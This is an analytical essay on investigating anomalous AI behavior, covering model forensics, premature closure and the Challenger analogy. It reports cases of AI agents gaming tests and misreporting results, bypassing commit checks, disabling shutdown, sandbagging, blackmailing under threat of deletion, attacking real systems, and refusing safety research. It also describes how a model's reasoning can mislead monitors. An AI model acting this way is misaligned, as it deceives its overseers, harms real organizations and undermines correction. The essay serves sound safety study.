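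Bhartia and McPeters worked on the satellite data, so they have an interest in correcting the story. The climate science blog RealClimate (2017) supports their account but relies partly on their statements. Their account fits the dates, since NASA submitted its abstract five months before the British paper appeared.

NASA also missed an earlier warning. In October 1983, Shanklin wrote to one of its centers to ask whether satellites could confirm the low values at Halley Bay. Staff forwarded the letter within that center, but there is no record that it reached the satellite team, which was at another center. The team could not have answered then, because its processing ran about nine months behind.

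### How these procedures carry over to AI

OPERA and NASA both looked for faults in their equipment first, which is sensible because such faults are common and often easy to find. In AI, the equipment includes the servers, the system prompt and any model that acts as a judge. The Thai characters in Claude's replies came from misconfigured servers, and studying the model's training would not have revealed that. Repeating a test on the same servers with the same judge may reproduce the fault, as OPERA's short-pulse test did, so a useful replication changes the part that might be broken.

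An independent check can also be wrong, as the South Pole station's readings were. NASA's team had no obvious reason to doubt those readings, which looked normal. If one audit finds a strange result and another doesn't, developers should examine both before deciding which to believe.

NASA could recover its low readings because its software had flagged them rather than deleted them. Staff extended the standard profiles and reprocessed the data. FRB 010724 was also found in old records. By contrast, nobody could recover data on interference around Parkes from before the monitor was installed. An AI laboratory that discards transcripts its judge cannot classify may lose evidence of behavior it has no category for.

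Physicists had adopted the 5-sigma convention before the 750 GeV excess appeared, so nobody could lower the standard because the result was exciting. AI developers could also decide in advance what would count as a real change in a model's behavior. But 5 sigma is a standard for announcing discoveries, and it would be far too strict for deciding whether to withdraw a chatbot that flatters distressed users. Waiting for more evidence could harm those users, whereas nobody was in danger during the nine months it took to settle the neutrino question.

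OPERA published its result without an explanation, which let other experiments check it. Anthropic also reported Claude's "spiritual bliss" conversations without explaining them, and other researchers then looked for similar conversations in models from several companies. OpenAI, by contrast, published its account of the goblins only after it had found a cause.

### Where the comparison fails

Physicists could recheck a 2011 neutrino measurement in 2012 because neutrinos had not changed, but a chatbot may change from one week to the next. The GPT-4o update that flattered users was in use for less than a week, which was too short for outsiders to plan a careful study. A developer can address this problem by saving the old version. It can then repeat a conversation thousands of times from any chosen point (resampling), which is far cheaper than sending another neutrino beam. Outsiders depend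 on the developer to run these tests or give them access.

Kuhn thought that recognizing an anomaly requires precise expectations. Physicists also had these, but no theory predicts how often a language model should mention goblins when it is working properly. Developers can use an earlier model as a baseline, but that model may have faults of its own.

CERN's use of shorter pulses could not change the neutrinos' speed, but an AI model may recognize a test and behave differently. If a strange behavior disappears when investigators repeat the test, the first result may have been a fluke or the model may have become more cautious. More realistic tests can help separate these explanations, though added realism did not significantly change the rate of cheating in Kissane and colleagues' coding audits.

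Publishing a result can also affect later models, which may encounter it in training or on the web. Some of the other companies' models that reached a similar spiritual state in 2026 may have learned the pattern from text about Claude. If so, their behavior is not an independent replication. Researchers could check by repeating the experiment with models whose training data end before May 2025, when Anthropic described Claude's conversations.

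## Testing rival explanations of what a model did

Even after developers have ruled out faulty equipment and chance, they may disagree about why a model acted as it did. Suppose an AI agent deletes the code that monitors it. If it was only trying to speed up a slow program, a filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should prevent a repeat. If it was trying to escape oversight, it would probably find a way around the filter, so the developer would need stronger and more expensive safeguards. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, uses this example to argue for model forensics, which means investigating the reasons for a model's behavior after the event.

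The paper behind the post, *Model Incrimination*, describes a two-step procedure. Investigators read the model's chain of thought to collect possible explanations, then change the model's instructions or surroundings and check which explanation correctly predicts the result. Nobody can look up the model's true motive, so the researchers rely on agreement between independent experiments. They practiced on six tasks in which AI agents did something worrying.

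### Misalignment or mistake

The post calls a bad action misalignment if the AI system "knew it violated user intent, but proceeded anyways," and a mistake if the system didn't realize it was causing harm.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested models on programming tasks that included a test contradicting the rest of the task. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 runs. In one task it wrote a correct search program, added a line that returned the answer the test required for that exact input, and reported that "all tests pass successfully." It never explained the conflict. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 of 120 runs, but in 70 of those it explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test.

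By the post's definition, Kimi K3's behavior looks like misalignment, because its explanations show that it had identified the problem and cheated anyway. But a developer could learn about the cheating by reading Kimi's report. Gemini's silence is harder to classify because Gemini may not have realized that the user would care about the conflict, although a line written for a single input suggests that it had at least found the conflict. Asking the models about their principles would not have helped, since in 200 written dilemmas about what to do, Kimi K3 never chose a shortcut and Gemini chose one twice.

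A model can also partly understand a situation. *AM-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that ignored an email telling staff to use a system's web interface. It instead assigned work in bulk through a programming interface, because that was efficient and still available. The benchmark grades whether a model's reasoning shows that it understood the situation and justified its action. When GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and three other models misbehaved, they showed partial reasoning more often than full reasoning. Anyone labeling such cases as either misalignment or mistakes has to decide how much a model must understand for its action to count as misalignment.

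### Ten alarming behaviors

The post lists ten behaviors that looked sinister until someone investigated them. The best known is blackmail. Hopman and colleagues studied a scenario in which Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion and blackmailed people in 86% of runs. Its prompt told it to consider what its situation implied for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals." When they removed that instruction, the rate fell to 18%. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate.

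In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 saw fake defamatory material about Anthropic in its search results and made up other results, as if to protect the company. Anthropic found that the model had mistaken the material for a prompt injection, an attack hidden in text, which it had been trained to ignore.

Confusion about instructions explains several of the other cases. Some models solving math problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the behavior disappeared when the instructions said which task took priority. DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a math test after reading that a high score would affect its deployment, often because it took this information as an instruction to underperform. Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a general prompt to help GPT-3.5 solve math problems, but it often included the answers to the practice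 questions. It stopped when it had to state after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this.

These cases show that an alarming act doesn't establish a bad motive, but they are not a fair sample. The researchers chose them to make that point, and nobody has counted how many similar investigations ended with a worse explanation. At least four of the ten come from the post's own work or from Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who advised the earlier case studies in *Why Did My Model Do That?*. Three come from Anthropic's reports on its own models. Most of the ten are also staged tests, which are more likely than ordinary work to contain conflicting instructions.

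Some of the listed explanations are less benign than they seem. Claude Mythos Preview used aggressive methods that its users would not have endorsed, apparently because it was too driven to finish their tasks. If it recognized that they would object, this was misalignment by the post's definition. In the blackmail case, the instruction clearly contributed, but 18% of runs is still a substantial share, and the model may have acted deliberately even if the instruction nudged it.

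Other researchers have reached harsher conclusions about misbehavior. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. They class these actions as alignment failures. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that current models are misaligned in ordinary use too, mainly because training on hard-to-check tasks rewards them for appearing to succeed.

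### Why behavior does not settle the motive

An observation favors one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators see a 1% chance that their agent is trying to escape oversight, and otherwise think it is confused. An agent trying to escape would delete its monitoring code in 4% of runs, and a confused agent would do so in 2%, so a deletion raises the chance only to about 2%. Now suppose the agent also altered a log to hide the deletion. An agent trying to escape would do this half the time, but a confused one would do it only once in 1,000 times, so the chance rises to about 91%. Investigators therefore look for acts, such as a cover-up, that would be very unlikely if the innocent explanation were true.

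The calculation assumes that the investigators have thought of the right explanations. Few people would have guessed that Claude invented search results because it suspected an attack.

Investigators may also want to know whether a goal is the model's own. In many experiments on deception, the researchers supply the goal. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that the resulting behavior is consistent with the goal coming entirely from outside the model, and that no existing experiment settles whether it does. Investigators can make progress in model forensics without an answer. The post treats a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain what a model does across many situations, which is enough to predict its behavior and choose a safeguard. This account may be too simple for some models, since one part of a network could drive an action while another part represents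 disapproval of it.

### Four tools and their weaknesses

Anthropic used four methods to investigate an attack Claude Mythos 5 carried out during a security exercise. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its chain of thought, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this as an explanation but later classified the behavior as misalignment.

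Investigators usually begin with the chain of thought. Mythos 5's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three places, or 1% of its actions. Anthropic then showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The comparison is not exact, because Anthropic asked the copies whether the evidence was real, while the original model could ignore the question, as it did 27% of the time. But in 72% of cases its reasoning described the evidence as part of the simulation. The model could evidently recognize signs of a real system, but something in the long record of its own work had changed how it interpreted them.

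A chain of thought may therefore be misleading, but investigators still need it because it can suggest explanations they would otherwise miss. The post points out that even a monitor that could answer any yes-or-no question about a model would have limited use if nobody knew what to ask.

To ask a follow-up question, investigators cut the transcript off at a chosen point and insert a message from a person. The answers depend heavily on the wording. Mythos 5 often responded differently to "What's going on?" than to a direct question about the real internet. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally and in 27% when the question was described as a private note. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing after admitting some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Models can also be trained to deny hidden behaviors,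 as Sheshadri and colleagues did with theirs, so a denial is weak evidence that a behavior is absent.

Resampling gives better evidence of the cause, because investigators can edit the transcript before each re-run and see whether the model's actions change. Anthropic added signs that the internet was real to the transcript, just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to the upload. The share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without these signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the server was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of runs.

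These results suggest that it made little difference to Mythos 5 whether the target was real, but the model may also have kept going partly because it was already going. That explanation fits neither a deliberate violation nor a simple misunderstanding. Anthropic found evidence for it by inserting a reminder to leave alone any system the task did not name. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came last in the transcript, but in only 40% when three more turns of its own work followed.

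Edits are hard to interpret when several causes work together. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email to investors for a company whose main client was using the company's product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model disclosed the problem in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling details lowered the rate to 35%, and it approached 3% only when the researchers also removed several other concerns. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect on its own, but lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once other concerns were gone. An investigator who tested one factor at a time would have concluded that the country didn't matter. The model's own explanations were not a good guide either, since the ethical details had the largest effect but were not the reason it gave most often.

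Detecting small effects also requires many runs. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated investigator that samples 30 responses to each version of a prompt. At that sample size, a rate near 50% has to change by about 25 percentage points before the difference clearly stands out from chance. Detecting a change from 18% to 13% would require roughly 400 responses per version.

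Resampling has two other weaknesses. The earlier part of the transcript still contains any previous misbehavior, which may encourage the model to continue it. An investigator who tries enough edits will also probably find one that makes almost any misbehavior disappear. It is safer to decide beforehand what an edit should change and what result each explanation predicts.

The fourth method is to examine the network's internal activity. One of Anthropic's tools describes this activity in ordinary language, though its descriptions can include made-up details. Another scores single words only, by measuring how closely the activity resembles what normally precedes each word. Anthropic gives a finding more weight when both tools point to similar concepts.

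Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity help to identify the causes of its behavior. They gave AI agents a transcript and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behavior. Some agents could also use one of three such tools, but none of the tools improved their predictions. The tools' descriptions usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, which the agents could already see in the transcript, but almost never a causal link between them. Most of the behaviors were simple, such as a coding error caused by misleading names, so the tools may do better on elaborate deception. For now, the researchers recommend treating causal claims from such tools as suggestive only.

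Internal evidence is also hard to explain to people outside the field. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that people will take strong action only if the evidence includes behavior that many of them can understand. Examining the network's internals could still help investigators find an input that makes the model do something plainly bad.

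Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But both depend on the model's stated reasons being accurate, which was in dispute for Mythos 5. Comparing edited and unedited transcripts gives better evidence about causes, if the edit changes only one thing.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and the blocked commit

*Model Incrimination* applied these methods to a much less dramatic case, in which Kimi K2 Thinking was asked to add a type checker to a software library. A type checker looks for places where code uses the wrong kind of data, such as text where a number belongs. Kimi had to make the checker run before every commit (the step that saves a change to the project's history) and then commit one small file.

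The library already contained a great many type errors, so the checker blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix all the errors or violate its instructions by bypassing the checker. It bypassed the checker in 13% of runs. Its chain of thought included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work," and it sometimes reasoned that its approach was more proper than the user's.

The researchers first asked whether Kimi was avoiding work or had misunderstood the task, and then whether it knew the developer would disapprove. They derived a prediction from each explanation.

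| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi avoids laborious work | It uses fewer workarounds when there are fewer errors | The rate fell smoothly |
| Kimi thinks it should leave the errors alone | It sometimes says so when asked about the situation in the third person | It never did |
| Kimi knows the developer would disapprove | After a workaround, it more often chooses a narrow review that would miss it | It did not |

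The investigators concluded that Kimi's laziness was real, meaning that it had a stable tendency to choose whatever took less effort, and they found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They warned that this conclusion could easily be wrong. Kimi may have recognized the review as a test, or the choice of reviews may have confused it. Kimi may also have been willing to cut corners but unwilling to hide that it had done so.

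That last possibility is serious because the definition of misalignment requires that a model knew it was disobeying, but not that it hid this. Kimi K3, a later model, cheated and openly reported it. If Kimi K2 Thinking behaved the same way, it would pass the review test even when it knew that it was disobeying.

The number of runs with a workaround also matters. Suppose 13 of 100 runs had a workaround, and Kimi chose the narrow review in none of those 13. The true rate of concealment after a workaround could still be about 20%, because at that rate 13 runs would include no concealment about one time in 18.

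The evidence for laziness also has a gap. A model that saw thousands of old errors might decide that the user could not have meant it to rewrite so much code. Like a lazy model, it would use fewer workarounds as the number of errors fell. The third-person question was supposed to rule out this misunderstanding, but Kimi K2 Thinking's answers can depend on who the question is about. *Why Did My Model Do That?* reports that in another of the group's case studies, Kimi called reading a secret file legitimate 80% of the time when the question was in the first person and never when it was in the third. What Kimi says about someone else's task may therefore differ from how it understands its own. The researchers could test for a misunderstanding by telling Kimi that the user knows about the errors and wants all of them fixed. If Kimi still used workarounds, a misunderstanding would be an unlikely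 explanation.

### Failures without a stable motive

Model forensics looks for a motive, but some failures may not have a stable one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how much of a model's error is consistent and how much varies from one attempt to the next. They run a model many times on the same task and divide its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

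incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. An incoherence of 0 means the model fails in the same way every time, as it would if it consistently pursued the wrong goal. An incoherence of 1 means its errors are entirely inconsistent.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning and the number of actions it took. Models tend to reason longer on hard questions, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, though about as accurate. Sonnet 4 gave a different response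 in nearly every attempt when asked about being disconnected.

Larger models were not consistently more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, incoherence fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that steps toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal before they learned to pursue it reliably.

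Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their tests cannot show whether this holds when training gives a model the wrong goal, because nearly all the tasks had a clear correct answer and a suitable training objective. They acknowledge that bias could dominate if the objective were faulty. The models they tested are also well behind those of late 2026.

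A high incoherence score does not rule out a motive either. If each of Kimi K2 Thinking's runs counts as 1 when it used a workaround and 0 when it did not, and 0 is the correct result, the average is 0.13. Bias² is then 0.13² = 0.017, variance is 0.13 × 0.87 = 0.113, and the total error is 0.13. Incoherence is 0.113 / 0.13 = 0.87, so by this measure 87% of Kimi's error is inconsistent, yet the rate of workarounds rises and falls predictably with the amount of work. Low incoherence is ambiguous too, because a model that lacks the skill for a task may fail in the same way every time.

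The two approaches fit together if investigators treat the absence of a motive as another explanation to test. If a strange act appears at the same low rate whatever they change, and takes a different form each time, it is probably noise. Averaging the answers from several attempts would then help, because it reduces variance but not bias. But averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

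### The records an investigation needs

To run any of these experiments, investigators have to recreate the situation in which the model acted. According to the post, they need at least the full message history and snapshots of the file system. These may not be enough if the agent used live websites or other outside services, which will have changed. Investigators can have a language model imitate the missing responses, but an unrealistic imitation might change the agent's behavior. The work is slow, so a developer can investigate only a few cases, and its monitors must not raise too many false alarms.

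*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites a study that sorts the traces left by an autonomous agent into five groups: its context, its configuration, what it executed, its exchanges with the underlying model and its scheduled tasks. According to the study, randomness in the model's decisions fundamentally limits any reconstruction of events. Re-running a saved transcript shows how often the model would act a certain way from that point, but not why it did so in the original run. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real. When Anthropic re-ran the transcript, the model continued the attack in most runs, so it may have stopped the first time only by chance.

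The records also have to show what the model could see at each moment. During long tasks, software condenses the earlier part of the transcript to save space. This happened twice in the Mythos 5 run, and after the second time, the share of answers in which the model acknowledged a real-world impact rose from nearly zero to about 40%. An investigator who had the complete transcript but not the condensed version would be questioning a model with different information from what it had during the run.

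Developers may need these records months later. For example, Anthropic discovered in August 2026 that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems in January. Developers also need to keep the exact version of the model, because other models may behave differently. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

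## Explaining an anomaly away too early

Because these investigations are slow, developers have to decide when a harmless explanation is good enough to end one. The argument that they tend to stop too early has four steps:

1. Most anomalies prove benign.
2. A benign explanation is cheap, and the people responsible welcome it.
3. Once they accept it, they stop looking.
4. They therefore file the rare serious case with the harmless ones.

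### The four steps and their weak points

Anthropic's reports offer some support for the first step. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of behavior, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and assessed their real-world impact as minimal. But an act that does little harm can still have a worrying cause. In one of the four categories, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The number of benign verdicts is also weak evidence, because a serious case can be counted as benign if the inquiry ends too early.

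A benign explanation is often easy to act on, since correcting a server setting is much faster than retraining a model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* predicts that companies will resist evidence of misalignment partly because a serious response is expensive. But some people don't welcome a benign explanation, because a set-up error embarrasses whoever made it and an alarming story can bring a researcher attention. Benign explanations are also often correct, which is why people try them first.

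Doctors call the third step premature closure, which means accepting a diagnosis and ending the inquiry before testing the diagnosis properly. Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine*, examined 100 cases of diagnostic error and found that premature closure was the most common single cause. Because the study included only cases of error, it cannot show how often doctors stop early and are right. A doctor can also treat a patient for the most likely illness while still checking for others.

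The last step resembles what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to damage them. When engineers found damage after some flights, they analyzed it, concluded that a safety margin remained and approved the next launch. They came to expect damage that they had once treated as a warning. On a cold morning in January 1986, a joint failed and the seven people aboard Challenger died. Vaughan argued that the people involved had mostly followed the rules.

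Charles Perrow, another sociologist, objected that this account explains the launch decision by culture rather than power. Some engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, still did not see the damage as normal. Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo six months before the launch that lives could be lost. The night before the launch, engineers advised against it, but managers overruled them. If Perrow is right, better analysis of anomalies would not have been enough, because the engineers also needed the authority to stop the launch.

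An organization that keeps its records can reopen a misfiled case, and a persistent fault will probably occur again. But the recurrence helps only if people treat it as a reason to doubt their first explanation. At NASA, each flight that returned safely seemed to confirm that the damage was acceptable.

### Anthropic's verdict in July

Anthropic's investigation of its own cybersecurity evaluations is a good test of the argument, because the company published a mostly benign explanation and revised it within six weeks. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three Claude models had entered the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had begun its review only a week earlier. It considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software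 that runs a test).

The company had several reasons. The models had wrongly been told in their prompts that they had no internet access. Such exercises often contain realistic details, so a model could not conclude from a realistic target alone that it had left the simulation. None of the models pursued a goal of its own. The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it identified its target as real.

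The same announcement contained evidence against this verdict. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real, but continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Anthropic acknowledged that how far Mythos 5 went was not ideal, but still said the model had believed it was in a simulation.

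Anthropic's inquiry was still open. The company promised to update its findings and was arranging an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentioned that an in-depth analysis was under way. But the company had decided too early what the models believed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was more cautious when it disclosed a separate incident involving Mythos 5 on August 4. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI's researchers were not yet sure to what extent the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario."

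Irregular built the tests Anthropic used, and its *Addressing Recent Incidents* also emphasizes the set-up, focusing on the Opus 4.7 incident. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name for the exercise without noticing that it matched a real web domain. Models from several customers mistook that domain for part of the challenge. Such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. They were hard to spot because the logs of a hacking exercise are full of suspicious activity anyway.

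Irregular does not think the incident shows anything notable about any specific model's abilities or behavior, because the real site was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken into it. That is a good argument about ability, but it doesn't explain why a model was willing to attack a site it recognized as real. If models from several developers made the same mistake, the fault may be common, but that isn't a reason to ignore it. The set-up error also cannot explain why most runs stayed inside the simulation. Irregular accepted responsibility for the name, so it had little to gain from this account of the set-up.

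### The tests that changed the verdict

On September 9, Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. The company had relied on the model's own statements, and wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed."

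Much of the new evidence came from re-running and questioning Mythos 5. Separate copies of the model usually recognized signs of the real internet that the original had dismissed, and stronger signs did not make the model less likely to proceed. The first comparison is slightly unfair to the original, because the copies saw each piece of evidence without the preceding context, which included the false assurance that there was no internet access. A model relying on that assurance would have had some reason to interpret the same evidence differently.

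The false assurance does not explain how the model's answers changed over time. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. By action 250 the share had fallen to about 15%, and it was near zero when the model carried out the plan more than a thousand actions later. The instructions had not changed and evidence that the internet was real had accumulated, so a model making an honest mistake should have become less sure that it was in a simulation.

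The tests on Opus 4.7 gave a different result. It usually acknowledged that the company was real, but in 75% of answers it also claimed to have permission. Adding a record showing that the business was long established barely changed how often it acted against the site (69% of runs before and 67% after). A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the user reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 therefore seems to have carelessly assumed it had permission, which is close to part of the July explanation. But it had not checked, and when asked who had granted permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

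The internal research model did respond to whether its target was real. It always stopped when Anthropic inserted a thought stating that the situation was real, and never stopped when the inserted thought stated that it was a simulation. In July, Anthropic had cited this model's decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism about newer models, but the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs without an inserted thought.

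A single explanation, that the models falsely believed they were in a simulation, had covered three models that behaved differently. It fitted the research model fairly well, although that model had also interpreted the evidence one-sidedly. It did not fit Opus 4.7, which knew its target was real, and it explained very little about Mythos 5.

### From 141,000 transcripts to 481 million

Anthropic's first search also ended too early. To disclose the incidents quickly, the company had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed other transcripts in which Claude had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, and they included a fourth incident, the January attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

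The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. These included transcripts from training environments and from many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

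Finding all four known cases is reassuring, but it is a small test of the search. A method that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The reviewer may also have consistently missed certain kinds of incidents. When Anthropic ran one of its regular monitors, also based on Claude, on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning hidden, it flagged about 50%. The large search did find the Mythos 5 incident, so it was harder to mislead than the monitor. But by design it could not find misbehavior that left no trace of internet access.

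### Why Anthropic denies a new kind of misalignment

Anthropic considers the incidents more severe than anything in its earlier system cards but not a new kind of misalignment. It had seen milder versions when Claude Fable 5 justified price-fixing in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical, and when Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials. In the four incidents, each model worked alone on its assigned task. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the task and no attempts to evade oversight.

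These are good reasons not to describe the incidents as a rebellion. But "biased reasoning" is a broad category, and Anthropic admits it had not been measuring such reasoning closely before the investigation. Calling the behavior familiar may also make it seem more acceptable than it is, as happened with O-ring damage among NASA's engineers.

The training of Mythos 5 offers a closer parallel. Anthropic had made two versions of the model, one with early exercises that taught it to respect boundaries. The version without these exercises did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation the company had seen between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable and weak evidence suggested that the exercises made the model lazy. The company now calls removing them a mistake. Vaughan's account fits this case because staff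 accepted a small decline on the grounds that it was within the usual range. Perrow's criticism fits too, because the company also chose usability over a possible gain in safety.

### When a benign explanation should end an inquiry

Whether to stop investigating depends on how likely the case is to be serious, how well the evidence distinguishes between the explanations, and how much harm a mistake would do. In a hypothetical example, a developer has 10,000 anomalies in which a model attacked something it should not have, and 2% are serious. In the benign cases, the model mistook its target for a simulation. The developer first reads the model's own account, then re-runs the model, telling it clearly that the target is real.

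| | Serious | Benign | Share that is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All anomalies | 200 | 9,800 | 2.0% |
| Model claims it thought the target was simulated | 120 | 8,820 | 1.3% |
| Makes that claim, and stops when told the target is real | 24 | 8,379 | 0.3% |
| Makes that claim, but continues when told the target is real | 96 | 441 | 17.9% |

The claim hardly changes the odds, because the model makes it in 90% of benign cases and 60% of serious ones. The re-run is much more informative, because a model that was honestly mistaken stops 95% of the time and a misaligned one only 20%.

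If p is the chance that a case is serious, L the cost of missing a serious case and C the cost of finishing the inquiry, then continuing is worthwhile when

p × L > C

Suppose that finishing the inquiry takes 10 days of staff time and missing a serious case does harm equal to losing 1,000 days. The developer should continue the inquiry whenever p is above 10 / 1,000, or 1%. The model's claim alone leaves p at 1.3%, so the inquiry should go on. If the model stops the behavior when told the truth, p falls to 0.3% and the developer can close the case. If the behavior continues, closing the case would be a serious error. For a habit like the goblin metaphors, where a mistake might do harm equal to losing only 50 days, the threshold is 20%, and a plausible explanation is enough to close the case without a test.

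The threshold applies only if the inquiry is certain to find the truth. If the chance were 50%, the threshold would double to 2%, and the developer could reasonably stop after reading the model's claim. A quick re-run that distinguishes between the two explanations would still be well worth doing.

The most important number in the example is the 60%. If misaligned models claimed to have been in a simulation only 5% of the time, the claim would lower the chance of a serious case to about 0.1%, and the developer could stop investigating. Relying on Claude's stated beliefs in July made sense only if a model acting for bad reasons would rarely say the same thing. The tests published in September gave reason to doubt that.

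Some evidence does not favor either explanation. In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer of a software project. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. The file therefore did not support Mythos 5's conclusion.

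### Reading too much into an anomaly

The opposite error is to see intent in what is only confusion, chance or a fault in the set-up. For example, Claude 4.5 models refused to help with certain kinds of safety research, including work on reducing self-preservation in AI, which could suggest that they were protecting themselves. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Anthropic investigated similar refusals and found that the models may have taken the requests for attempts to trick them into breaking their rules.

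News reports can add an intention that the evidence does not support. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the models "broke out" of the test environment. Anthropic had said that the models used an open connection, so they did not have to defeat a barrier. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, exploited an unknown vulnerability to get out. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, complains in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people have lumped these incidents together even though different things went wrong. He thinks the common problem was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

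The post on warning shots argues that sensational reports also make true cases less credible later. It doesn't measure this effect, but the reasoning is sound. If nine of the last ten alarming stories turned out to be exaggerated, an official has reason to doubt the next one, even if it is much better documented. An organization that wants people to believe its serious reports should therefore correct the exaggerated ones too.

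Even the revised verdict on Mythos 5 could attribute too much to the model. One of Anthropic's tools for describing a model's internal activity found signs of rationalization in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%), with descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing." But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the tool may only have been describing the text. Anthropic treats this evidence as weak.

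Järviniemi and colleagues go further and suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning," probably out of a drive to complete its task. They listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. All those they observed favored a simulation, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other tested model, including less capable ones. A simpler explanation, which Anthropic considers possible, is that models learn to assume they are in a simulation because training takes place largely in simulations. This would produce one-sided mistakes without any motive. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, it said an attack would harm a real person.

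### How to test an explanation

A good explanation should predict something that investigators have not yet seen. If a mistaken internet connection had been the main cause of Mythos 5's behavior, the model should have behaved better when testers connected it on purpose. AISI had connected it on purpose, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of AISI's 43 runs. AISI's first report cast doubt on the operational explanation just five days after Anthropic's July announcement.

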